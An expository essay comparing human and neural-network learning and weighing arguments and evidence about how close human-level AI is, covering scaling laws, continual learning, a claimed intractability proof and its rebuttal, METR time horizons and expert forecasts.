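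In-context learning is fast, but the model loses what it learned once the examples leave its input. Some models accept a million tokens in one input. If an English token averages three quarters of a word, that is 750,000 words, or what a person says in 50 days at 15,000 words a day. Over three years in a job, a person would say about 16 million words at that rate, without counting anything they heard, read or saw. Long inputs also take a lot of computation, because a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

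Fellous and colleagues point out that animals learn over many time scales, from seconds to a lifetime, while language models have only two, slow training and fast use. No process like replay connects the two. If a user points out a mistake, a model can avoid it for the rest of the conversation, then make it again in the next one.

### Variety and repetition

The examples a learner gets can affect whether it looks for a rule or memorises answers. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield tested this on 530 people and small transformers in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (2026). People saw seven pictures and seven numbers alternating around a ring, with a picture in the middle. They had to press the number that went with the middle picture. Nobody told them that this picture also appeared in the ring and that the right number was always three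 steps clockwise from it. Each picture also kept the same number throughout training, so people could either find the rule or memorise the pairs.

The researchers varied how often each picture appeared in the middle:

frequency of a picture ∝ 1 ÷ rankᵅ

With α = 0, all the pictures are equally common. With α = 4, the most common picture accounts for 92% of the trials, and the second most common appears a sixteenth as often. After training, one test used new pictures, so only the rule could help. Another tested memory alone by putting a familiar picture in the middle of a ring of new ones. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

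| Training examples | Learner | Correct using the rule | Correct using memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common (α = 0) | People | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| All equally common (α = 0) | Transformers | about 100% | about 10% |
| One very common (α = 4) | People | 17.0% | 97.4% |
| One very common (α = 4) | Transformers | about 10% | about 100% |

Both the transformers and the people switched from the rule to memory at around α = 1, and very few learned both. But when half the trials used varied pictures and half used repeated ones, 62% of the transformers and 34% of the people learned both. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect a sharp switch in transformers. It proves that a simplified transformer learns a general rule instead of a shortcut only if the variety of its training data passes a threshold.

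The match is better evidence than many in this field because two other kinds of network did well in training without learning the rule. But a person who keeps seeing the same picture has little reason to look for a rule, so the switch could reflect any sensible way of saving effort.

The order of the examples affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied examples first used the rule better than people who saw the repeated ones first, and remembered the pairs just as well. Transformers forgot whichever strategy they had learned first. Evidently, people could memorise pairs after learning a rule without forgetting the rule, as we would expect if they store the two separately.

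Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield also looked for a mechanism shared by people and transformers. In the transformer, one part attaches information about each picture to the number three steps ahead, and a second part finds the number that carries information about the middle picture. To track where people looked, they blurred the screen except for a small window that people moved with the mouse. People trained on varied pictures usually uncovered the matching picture and then the number three steps ahead.

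The transformer links all the pairs at once, while people find one picture and then count. People would also find it hard to follow this rule without finding the picture and its number, so their mouse movements show that they used the rule but give little evidence of how their brains carried it out.

### When quick learning leaves little behind

People's two ways of learning also benefit from different kinds of practice. When a simple rule separates two categories, such as short lines from long ones, people learn better if they see one category first and then the other. When the categories depend on a combination of features that is hard to put into words, they learn better from a random mixture of both. Psychologists have often explained this difference by proposing two separate systems in the mind.

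Russin, Pavlick and Frank reproduced both effects in a single transformer in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (2025). They first trained it on many small tasks with simple rules, so that it learned to pick up new rules from examples in its input. They then gave it new tasks and let its weights change as well. When a task had a simple rule, the network worked it out from the examples in its input and made few errors, so its weights barely changed. When there was no simple rule, it made many errors and learned through its weights instead. If it saw one category at a time, it forgot the first while learning the second, so mixed practice worked better.

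The researchers found the same pattern in a task where an animal's colour and species determine its position on a grid. For example, "blue" might give the column and "alligator" the row. The learner sees 9 of the 25 combinations and has to place the rest. In an earlier study, 47 of 58 people succeeded when the examples came in an orderly sequence, compared with 36 of 60 when they were shuffled. The small transformer also did better with the orderly sequence, but that was because they had trained it on orderly sequences. More convincingly, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed the same advantage without special training.

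If errors drive lasting learning, then a learner who picks something up too easily should remember less of it. Russin and colleagues tested this by randomly blocking the network's access to some of the examples in its input. The network learned more slowly and made more errors, but later remembered more when it had no examples in its input. Similarly, when people have to keep more things in mind at once, they learn more slowly and retain more afterwards.

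This is good evidence that one network can behave like both of the psychologists' systems, though it doesn't show that the brain uses only one network. A released language model has only half of this arrangement, because its errors no longer change its weights.

### Do models need more examples than people?

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student does nearly as well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career. He added that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone scoring each attempt. He thinks they can do this because they have a reliable sense of how well they are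 doing, which emotions may help to provide.

Models take in far more text than any child hears. But comparing a model's entire training with a teenager's ten hours of driving leaves out the teenager's more than a decade of experience moving around and watching cars.

Researchers have tried to compare people and networks more fairly. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) reports that, within a few trials, both people and already trained networks worked out which features of photographs mattered. In *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024), people and image networks learned new categories under similar conditions and needed about the same amount of data. However, people could apply what they learned to new pictures straight away, while the networks first learned things specific to the training pictures and only later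 did well on new ones.

More recently, GPT-6 Astra learned ARC Prize's games in fewer moves than people typically needed. Sutskever's claim is therefore too broad if it covers learning within a single input. It is more plausible for learning that changes a model's weights. That kind of learning takes vast amounts of data, and practice on one skill can improve others surprisingly little.

Richard Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning, made a different objection in September 2025. He argued that a model trained to imitate text learns what a person would say next, whereas an animal learns by acting and seeing what happens. The objection applies well to pretraining. Reinforcement learning partly answers it, since a reasoning model learns from whether its own attempts succeed, but this learning also stops when developers release the model.

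### How much can evolution pass on?

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested comparing pretraining partly with evolution and partly with learning over a lifetime. A network starts with random weights, while a newborn's brain has been shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. If pretraining has to produce both what evolution built into the brain and what a child learns, it should need much more data than a child does.

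Whatever evolution found out, however, has to fit into the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes

A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, about 180 times as much as the human genome. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the genome has less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each, too little to list their strengths. Most of the genome also seems to do little, and the rest has to specify the whole body.

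Evolution therefore can't have given people anything like the contents of a language model. People have to learn vocabulary, history and programming during their lives, so evolution can't explain why a model needs so much more data to learn them. But a short instruction can save a learner a lot of data. An engineer can describe the built-in bias of a convolutional network, for example, in only a few lines. The genome has plenty of room for biases of this kind, for rules about how connections change, and for things like the chicks' expectation that hidden objects still exist.

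Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so well. He doesn't think it explains how well they learn mathematics or programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for. He concludes that people may have a better general method of learning. The genome gives this some support, because only a small part of it differs between people and other apes, and that part could more easily hold a few general improvements than a large stock of new knowledge.

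Another possible explanation is that mathematics and programming languages suit old human abilities, such as a sense of number and space, better than their recent origin suggests. People invented both, and kept the versions that other people could learn. Sutskever says he has ideas about what the better method is but can't discuss them, so nobody else can test them yet.

### Updating a model after release

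The simplest way to teach a trained network something new without making it forget much is to mix in old examples, much as the hippocampus is thought to do. For a language model, this means keeping a good sample of the original data and using extra compute to train on it again with every update. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that change less of the network.

In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta gave a language model a large set of memory slots, of which it uses only a few at a time. To teach it new facts, they changed only the slots that the model used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. Its score on questions it could answer before fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they retrained all the weights and 71% when they trained a small set of added weights, as Binz and colleagues did for Centaur. The model learned the new facts about equally well with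 all three methods.

The method resembles the hippocampus, which also protects memories by storing them separately. It may have the same drawback, since a fact stored in its own slots could be harder to connect with what else the model has learned.

Other researchers have tried to make models learn more from each new text. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT (June 2025) trained a model to write out the implications of a passage and then fine-tune itself on those notes. Afterwards it correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passage without having the text in front of it. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5%, barely above the 32.7% it scored without training on the passage at all. But as the model studied more passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

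Some products keep updating their models' weights after release. Systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements have long learned from what people click. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes programming software, said it was releasing new versions of its code-completion model throughout the day, trained on which suggestions programmers had accepted. Each of these systems does one narrow job and learns from all its users together. General assistants such as ChatGPT have mostly remembered individual users by saving notes as text and adding them to later inputs.

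Notes work well for facts, such as a user's job or preferred language, but much less well for the intuitive knowledge in Bengio's claim, which people often can't put into words.

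## What the evidence implies for building advanced AI

A machine that stops learning when its developers release it clearly differs from a person, but it could still become as capable as one. Bengio's argument is mainly about capability. *How Rogue AIs may Arise* presents it as hypotheses and claims, and the part about intelligence comes to this:

1. Brains are biological machines, and their intelligence comes from the computation they carry out rather than from what they are made of.
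2. A machine with human-level intelligence is therefore possible.
3. Researchers have found principles that can produce parts of human intelligence, and they have clues about the rest.
4. People could therefore build such a machine, perhaps sooner than most experts expected before 2023.
5. Computers can copy themselves, pool what they learn and read far more than any person, so a computer that learned as well as people do would surpass them.

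### Possible and near

We know from the brain that matter can be intelligent, just as people knew from birds that something heavier than air could fly long before anyone understood wings. The conclusion that such a machine is possible therefore doesn't depend on any discovery about AI, and it would hold even if every comparison between networks and people had failed.

Bengio thinks that anyone who rejects it must either believe that the mind has a supernatural ingredient or deny *computational functionalism*, the view that intelligence consists of computations that different materials can carry out. The physicist Roger Penrose denies computational functionalism. He starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues that a mathematician can see that such a statement is true, so the mathematician's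 mind can't be a computer program that follows those rules. But the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody could be sure of that for a program as complicated as a human mind. Most computer scientists and philosophers therefore reject the argument.

It is much harder to show that such a machine is near. For that, it matters what researchers have discovered and how much is left. The steps also require different kinds of likeness between people and machines:

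| Claim | Likeness it requires |
|---|---|
| A human-level machine is possible | None between people and today's AI |
| Researchers have found principles that can produce parts of intelligence | Shared ability |
| Those are the principles behind our own intelligence | Shared principle |
| People could soon build the whole machine | Shared ability in nearly everything, or a credible way to get there |
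| The machine would surpass people | Shared ability in learning |

Understanding the principles of human intelligence would probably be enough to build advanced AI, but engineers might also succeed with other principles. None of the claims requires a shared mechanism, so the failure to find one doesn't count against the argument.

### What computers add

Engineers already train large networks by running many copies, each of which processes different examples and calculates a correction to the weights. The training program averages the corrections and applies the result to every copy, so each copy benefits from the examples that all the others processed.

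People mostly have to use language to share what they learn. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, puts the rate at a few bits per second, while computers can exchange trillions of weights. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each come to 16 trillion bits, which would take a person about 50,000 years to recite at 10 bits per second. A good explanation can save a listener years of practice, but it is a poor way to pass on a skill like recognising faces.

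This advantage is smaller for models already in use, because their weights usually stay fixed. A million copies of an assistant can work for a million people without pooling what they learn.

Bengio concedes that evolution gave brains inductive biases that current AI lacks. He adds that evolution had to work with very little energy. A brain uses about 12 watts, whereas a cluster of 10,000 chips, of the kind engineers used to train the leading language models of 2023, uses around a million watts. Evolution may therefore never have tried energy-intensive designs that engineers can build.

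A brain also runs for much longer than a training run. Over 20 years, a brain running on 12 watts uses about 2.1 megawatt-hours. A million-watt cluster running for 100 days uses 2,400 megawatt-hours, over 1,100 times as much. But developers can copy the trained model at almost no cost, while every child has to learn from scratch. Engineers would value the brain's biases, but a company that can train a model once and sell it to everyone may be able to do without them.

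### The case for scale

Some researchers think that the known methods will be enough if companies keep adding data and computing power. The best evidence is that gradual error correction, with some changes in design and training data, has produced networks that recognise objects, write grammatical sentences and solve research-level mathematics problems. Several weaknesses that critics thought were permanent have disappeared, including the bias towards texture and poor performance on puzzles with unfamiliar rules. Bengio admitted that he had expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away. He thought they had come from scale alone, and that "minor algorithmic changes" might fill the remaining gap.

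In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured what scale does to a language model's loss. They found that it falls slowly but predictably:

loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Halving the loss therefore takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power. But even a small drop in average loss can reflect a new skill, such as getting the verb right in the rare sentences where the nearest noun is misleading.

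Human-written text will also run short eventually. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this, since a model can practise on any problem whose answer a program can check, including many in mathematics and programming. It is harder to check whether a research question is worth asking or whether a manager has treated an employee fairly, so success in mathematics may not carry over to such judgements. The case for scale depends a good deal on how much practice on checkable problems improves them.

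### The case for missing pieces

Bengio did not assume that scale would be enough. In the FAQ, he agreed that researchers often solve one problem only to discover another. He named four weaknesses: reasoning, models of the world, causality and estimates of uncertainty. His working hypothesis still relied on a large neural network, but one trained to reason, stay consistent, and generate plans and alternatives to what happened.

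A year later, Bengio suggested in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the missing breakthrough would combine GPT-4's knowledge of the world with AlphaGo's ability to plan. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly by looking ahead through many possible moves. It could do this because its designers had given it the exact rules of Go. In most real situations, a planner first has to learn what its actions will do.

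Reasoning models have since supplied part of that combination. LeCun still thinks the approach is wrong, and in September 2026 Alliancy quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*). In 2022 he argued for machines that learn to predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan. V-JEPA, the video network that predicts its own summary of the hidden parts of a video, follows this proposal.

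One of LeCun's older arguments is that a language model's errors add up over a long answer. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, it gets through 100 tokens without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and through 1,000 tokens almost never. But this assumes that the model can't recover. Reasoning models often backtrack from a wrong step and try another, so their long answers have turned out much better than this calculation suggests.

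The argument about world models is stronger. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, treats it as a claim about what a network can learn. A large enough network can represent almost any mechanism, including a model of how objects move, but ordinary training might never find the right weights. Experiments can therefore test LeCun's claim. The network that predicted orbits accurately but got the forces wrong supports his claim, as do the video models that scored close to chance on IntPhys 2. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games is evidence against a general inability to learn how a world works, though the worlds in those games are small and fully predictable.

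### The case for a more brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects human-level AI to come from a different method, closer to the brain's. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he estimates that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns everything it knows from scratch. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, supplies drives such as hunger and curiosity, which guide what the learning part pursues.

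Byrnes thinks the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, and that it is simple enough for researchers to find. He doubts language models mainly because people invented language, mathematics and science without a library of earlier answers to imitate. A method that can do this should need far less data than a language model, and perhaps far less computing power.

The genome's small size fits this view, and so does Sutskever's suspicion that people have a better general method of learning. But the genome could also hold many separate biases, which would be much harder to work out. Nobody yet knows how the cortex assigns credit for an error, let alone whether one method accounts for everything it learns.

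If Byrnes is right, Bengio's hypothesis that intelligence rests on a few principles is true, but the most important principle is still unknown. Progress in language models would then tell us little about timing. Someone might find the method next year or in 30 years, and benchmark scores would give no warning. (Tenenbaum also looks to the brain, but he expects it to contain much more built-in structure.)

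### The case that likeness doesn't matter

Engineers may take a few ideas from the brain and ignore the rest, as the Wright brothers did with birds. The brothers studied how birds twist their wings to turn and used the idea to steer their aeroplane, but they drove it with propellers, which no bird has.

Sutton made a historical case for this in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held back progress. General methods that could use more computing power eventually worked better. In 1997, for example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mostly by searching enormous numbers of positions, while many researchers had hoped to win with programs that understood chess as people do. Sutton described the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer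 vision.

Sutton's bitter lesson is about building human knowledge into AI systems, so it doesn't rule out principles shared by people and machines. Sutton recommends two general methods, search and learning, and people use both. Convolutional networks are one exception to the lesson, because they succeeded with a bias that engineers took from the visual system. Language models are an awkward example of the lesson, as Sutton has pointed out, because they depend heavily on knowledge that people wrote down.

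Bengio came to accept that AI need not resemble human intelligence, at least for judging danger. In 2024 he wrote that AI systems process information and reason differently from people, but that what matters is how well they solve problems. He also thought a machine would not need every human ability. If it matched the best AI researchers, a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies and have them develop its successor. How much this would speed up AI development is uncertain, because the copies would have to share computing power for their experiments.

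This is probably the best way to defend Bengio's conclusion, but it gives up some of his original evidence. If machines can become intelligent in a different way from humans, a network's resemblance to the brain is no longer a sign that engineers are close, and they have to look directly at what the machines can do.

### A proof that it can't be done?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thought may be a kind of computation and that recreating it may be possible in principle. But they claim to have proved that no one can feasibly do so by learning from data.

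They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect examples of what people do in different situations, with no errors in the data, and can use any learning method that exists or ever will. Each situation s is a string of up to n binary digits. The task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that meets this condition:

P(the program does something a person might do) ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

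Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, and |Bₛ| is the number that people might show in situation s. If there are ten possible behaviours and people might show two of them, a random choice succeeds 20% of the time. The program only has to beat this by a small margin, ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 ÷ nᵈ for some fixed d. With n = 100 and a margin of 1 ÷ n, 21% would be enough. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as the chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

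A problem is *tractable* if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². For n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, more than any computer could finish. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that Ingenia's problem is intractable, so more computing power would help only with very simple situations.

The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw any number of examples, each a string of binary digits labeled 0 or 1. It is guaranteed that either a short, fast program can predict every label or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to determine which is true.

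In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that the puzzle is *NP-hard*, even though the two possibilities are so far apart that it looks easy. NP-hard means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, although they haven't proved it.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour. We could give the method the strings in place of situations and the labels in place of behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program got 60% right, a perfect program must exist. If accuracy stayed near 50% after many attempts, there is almost certainly no perfect program. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. If the usual belief is right, no method can do that, so Ingenia can't have one.

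Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy", which looks human in easy tests and fails in an enormous number of other situations. They also apply the result to single abilities, such as language and perception. They argue that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to make and join the pieces would also be a fast way to make the whole.

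### What is wrong with the proof

The proof mistakenly treats the strings as human situations. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that they need not have anything to do with people, so a method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the puzzle. The proof works only if Ingenia's method can learn from *any* examples that a computer can generate quickly, as the technical appendix to the original article requires. This is much harder than learning what people do, and computer scientists have long known that some easily computed patterns can't feasibly be learned from examples.

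Guerzhoy shows the mistake by applying the proof to the labels of photographs in ImageNet instead of human behaviour. Every step still applies, so the proof would imply that no network can learn to classify the photographs, which networks have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that arbitrary strings lack. Chess players make legal moves, and people mostly write sentences that follow a grammar. A learner with a suitable inductive bias can use this structure, as convolutional networks use the structure of photographs. To prove that human behaviour can't feasibly be learned from examples, someone would have to define that behaviour mathematically and show that no feasible learner has the right bias for it, and nobody has done either.

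One possible repair is to point out that people can follow almost any procedure with pencil and paper, including ones that scramble their input beyond recognition. Some patterns in human behaviour would then be impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy replies that people often write down their intermediate steps, and seeing these makes the learner's job much easier. This is why training data with worked solutions helps language models. If the learner sees only the results, its failure may be uninteresting, just as our inability to predict a message in a secret code without the key tells us little about human intelligence.

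Van Rooij and colleagues also say that real engineers face a harder task than Ingenia, whose data are perfect. Real engineers do have worse data, but Ingenia has to succeed on any possible set of examples, which makes Ingenia's task harder than the real one. The result therefore doesn't set a minimum difficulty for building AI.

Guerzhoy's objection convincingly refutes the proof but doesn't establish the opposite, and he says that no one has proved human behaviour to be learnable. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original article. In 2026, van Rooij and Guest repeated in another journal that training can never produce human-level cognition. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, which announced their article, doesn't address his objection.

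Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution, a physical process that produced beings with human-level language. If producing them were intractable for any physical process, their existence would be either an incredible stroke of luck or a sign that computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard. This is a good reply to the claim that creating human-level minds is infeasible, but it is weaker against the narrower claim that creating them by learning from examples of human behaviour is infeasible, because evolution had no such examples to learn from.

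Van Rooij and colleagues also treat *human-like* and *human-level* together, though the two differ. Their condition rewards a program for doing what people might do. A program that never made arithmetic mistakes would score badly in situations where people usually make them, even though it would be better at arithmetic. Even a valid proof that machines can't learn to imitate people would leave open whether they can learn to do people's work.

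### Measuring ability in hours

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures that kind of ability without examining how a model works. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same ones. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this decline to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's *time horizon*.

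| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and predate a March correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The last comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), where METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Too few of the tasks are long enough for the strongest models to fail them. METR's chart therefore can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

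A time horizon of 16 hours also doesn't mean that a model can replace someone for two working days. The model fails half of the tasks that take a person that long, and many employers would want it to succeed almost every time. The tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs, and their results are easier to score. A model that doesn't keep learning would be at a disadvantage in a new job, where an employee spends much of the first month learning how the company works.

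Even with these limits, the trend is better evidence of how close advanced AI is than any correlation with a brain scan. In METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024. If it doubled only every four months from 16 hours, it would reach 128 hours, or about three working weeks, after a year. This assumes that the trend continues and that longer tasks require more of the same skills. Someone who thinks current AI lacks a necessary component would expect the trend to break down at tasks where a worker has to learn something new and remember it.

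### Is it already here?

Some researchers think AI has already reached human-level intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, made this case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026. They argued that it would be unfair to require a machine to be perfect or to know every subject, because nobody expects this of an intelligent person. They also argued that intelligence doesn't have to work as it does in people. In their view, we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and language models already meet that standard. One of their examples is a version of the Turing test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

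That test is weak support on its own, because training on human text teaches a model to sound human. The wide range of problems that models now solve is better support. But we also expect an intelligent person to learn from experience over months, and models do this badly.

The critics don't agree on what is lacking. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that deep learning needs to be combined with other methods. In September 2026 he still disputed that GPT-6 Astra had reached human-level general intelligence, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*. Van Rooij and Guest object to treating good predictions as an explanation of the mind. According to Radboud University, Guest compares AI models with tide tables, which people used long before they knew what caused the tides. Their objection is a fair warning to psychologists, but a good tide table still helps sailors reach harbour,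 and the comment in *Nature* is about what AI can do.

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Chen and colleagues require broad competence at roughly the level of an ordinary person, while Bengio requires an AI to match or beat human experts at practically every mental task. A system could easily meet the first standard and fail the second.

### How soon?

Forecasts differ for the same reason, and also because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve. In 2023 Bengio gave a 95% chance that superhuman AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, he had expected it to take 20 to 100 years. According to The Decoder, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a roughly 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

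*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports forecasts of much slower progress. The median expert expected human-level AI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting other events, expected it in 2047. Both dates assume it arrives before 2100. The institute's definition is demanding, since the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. But the institute also thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.
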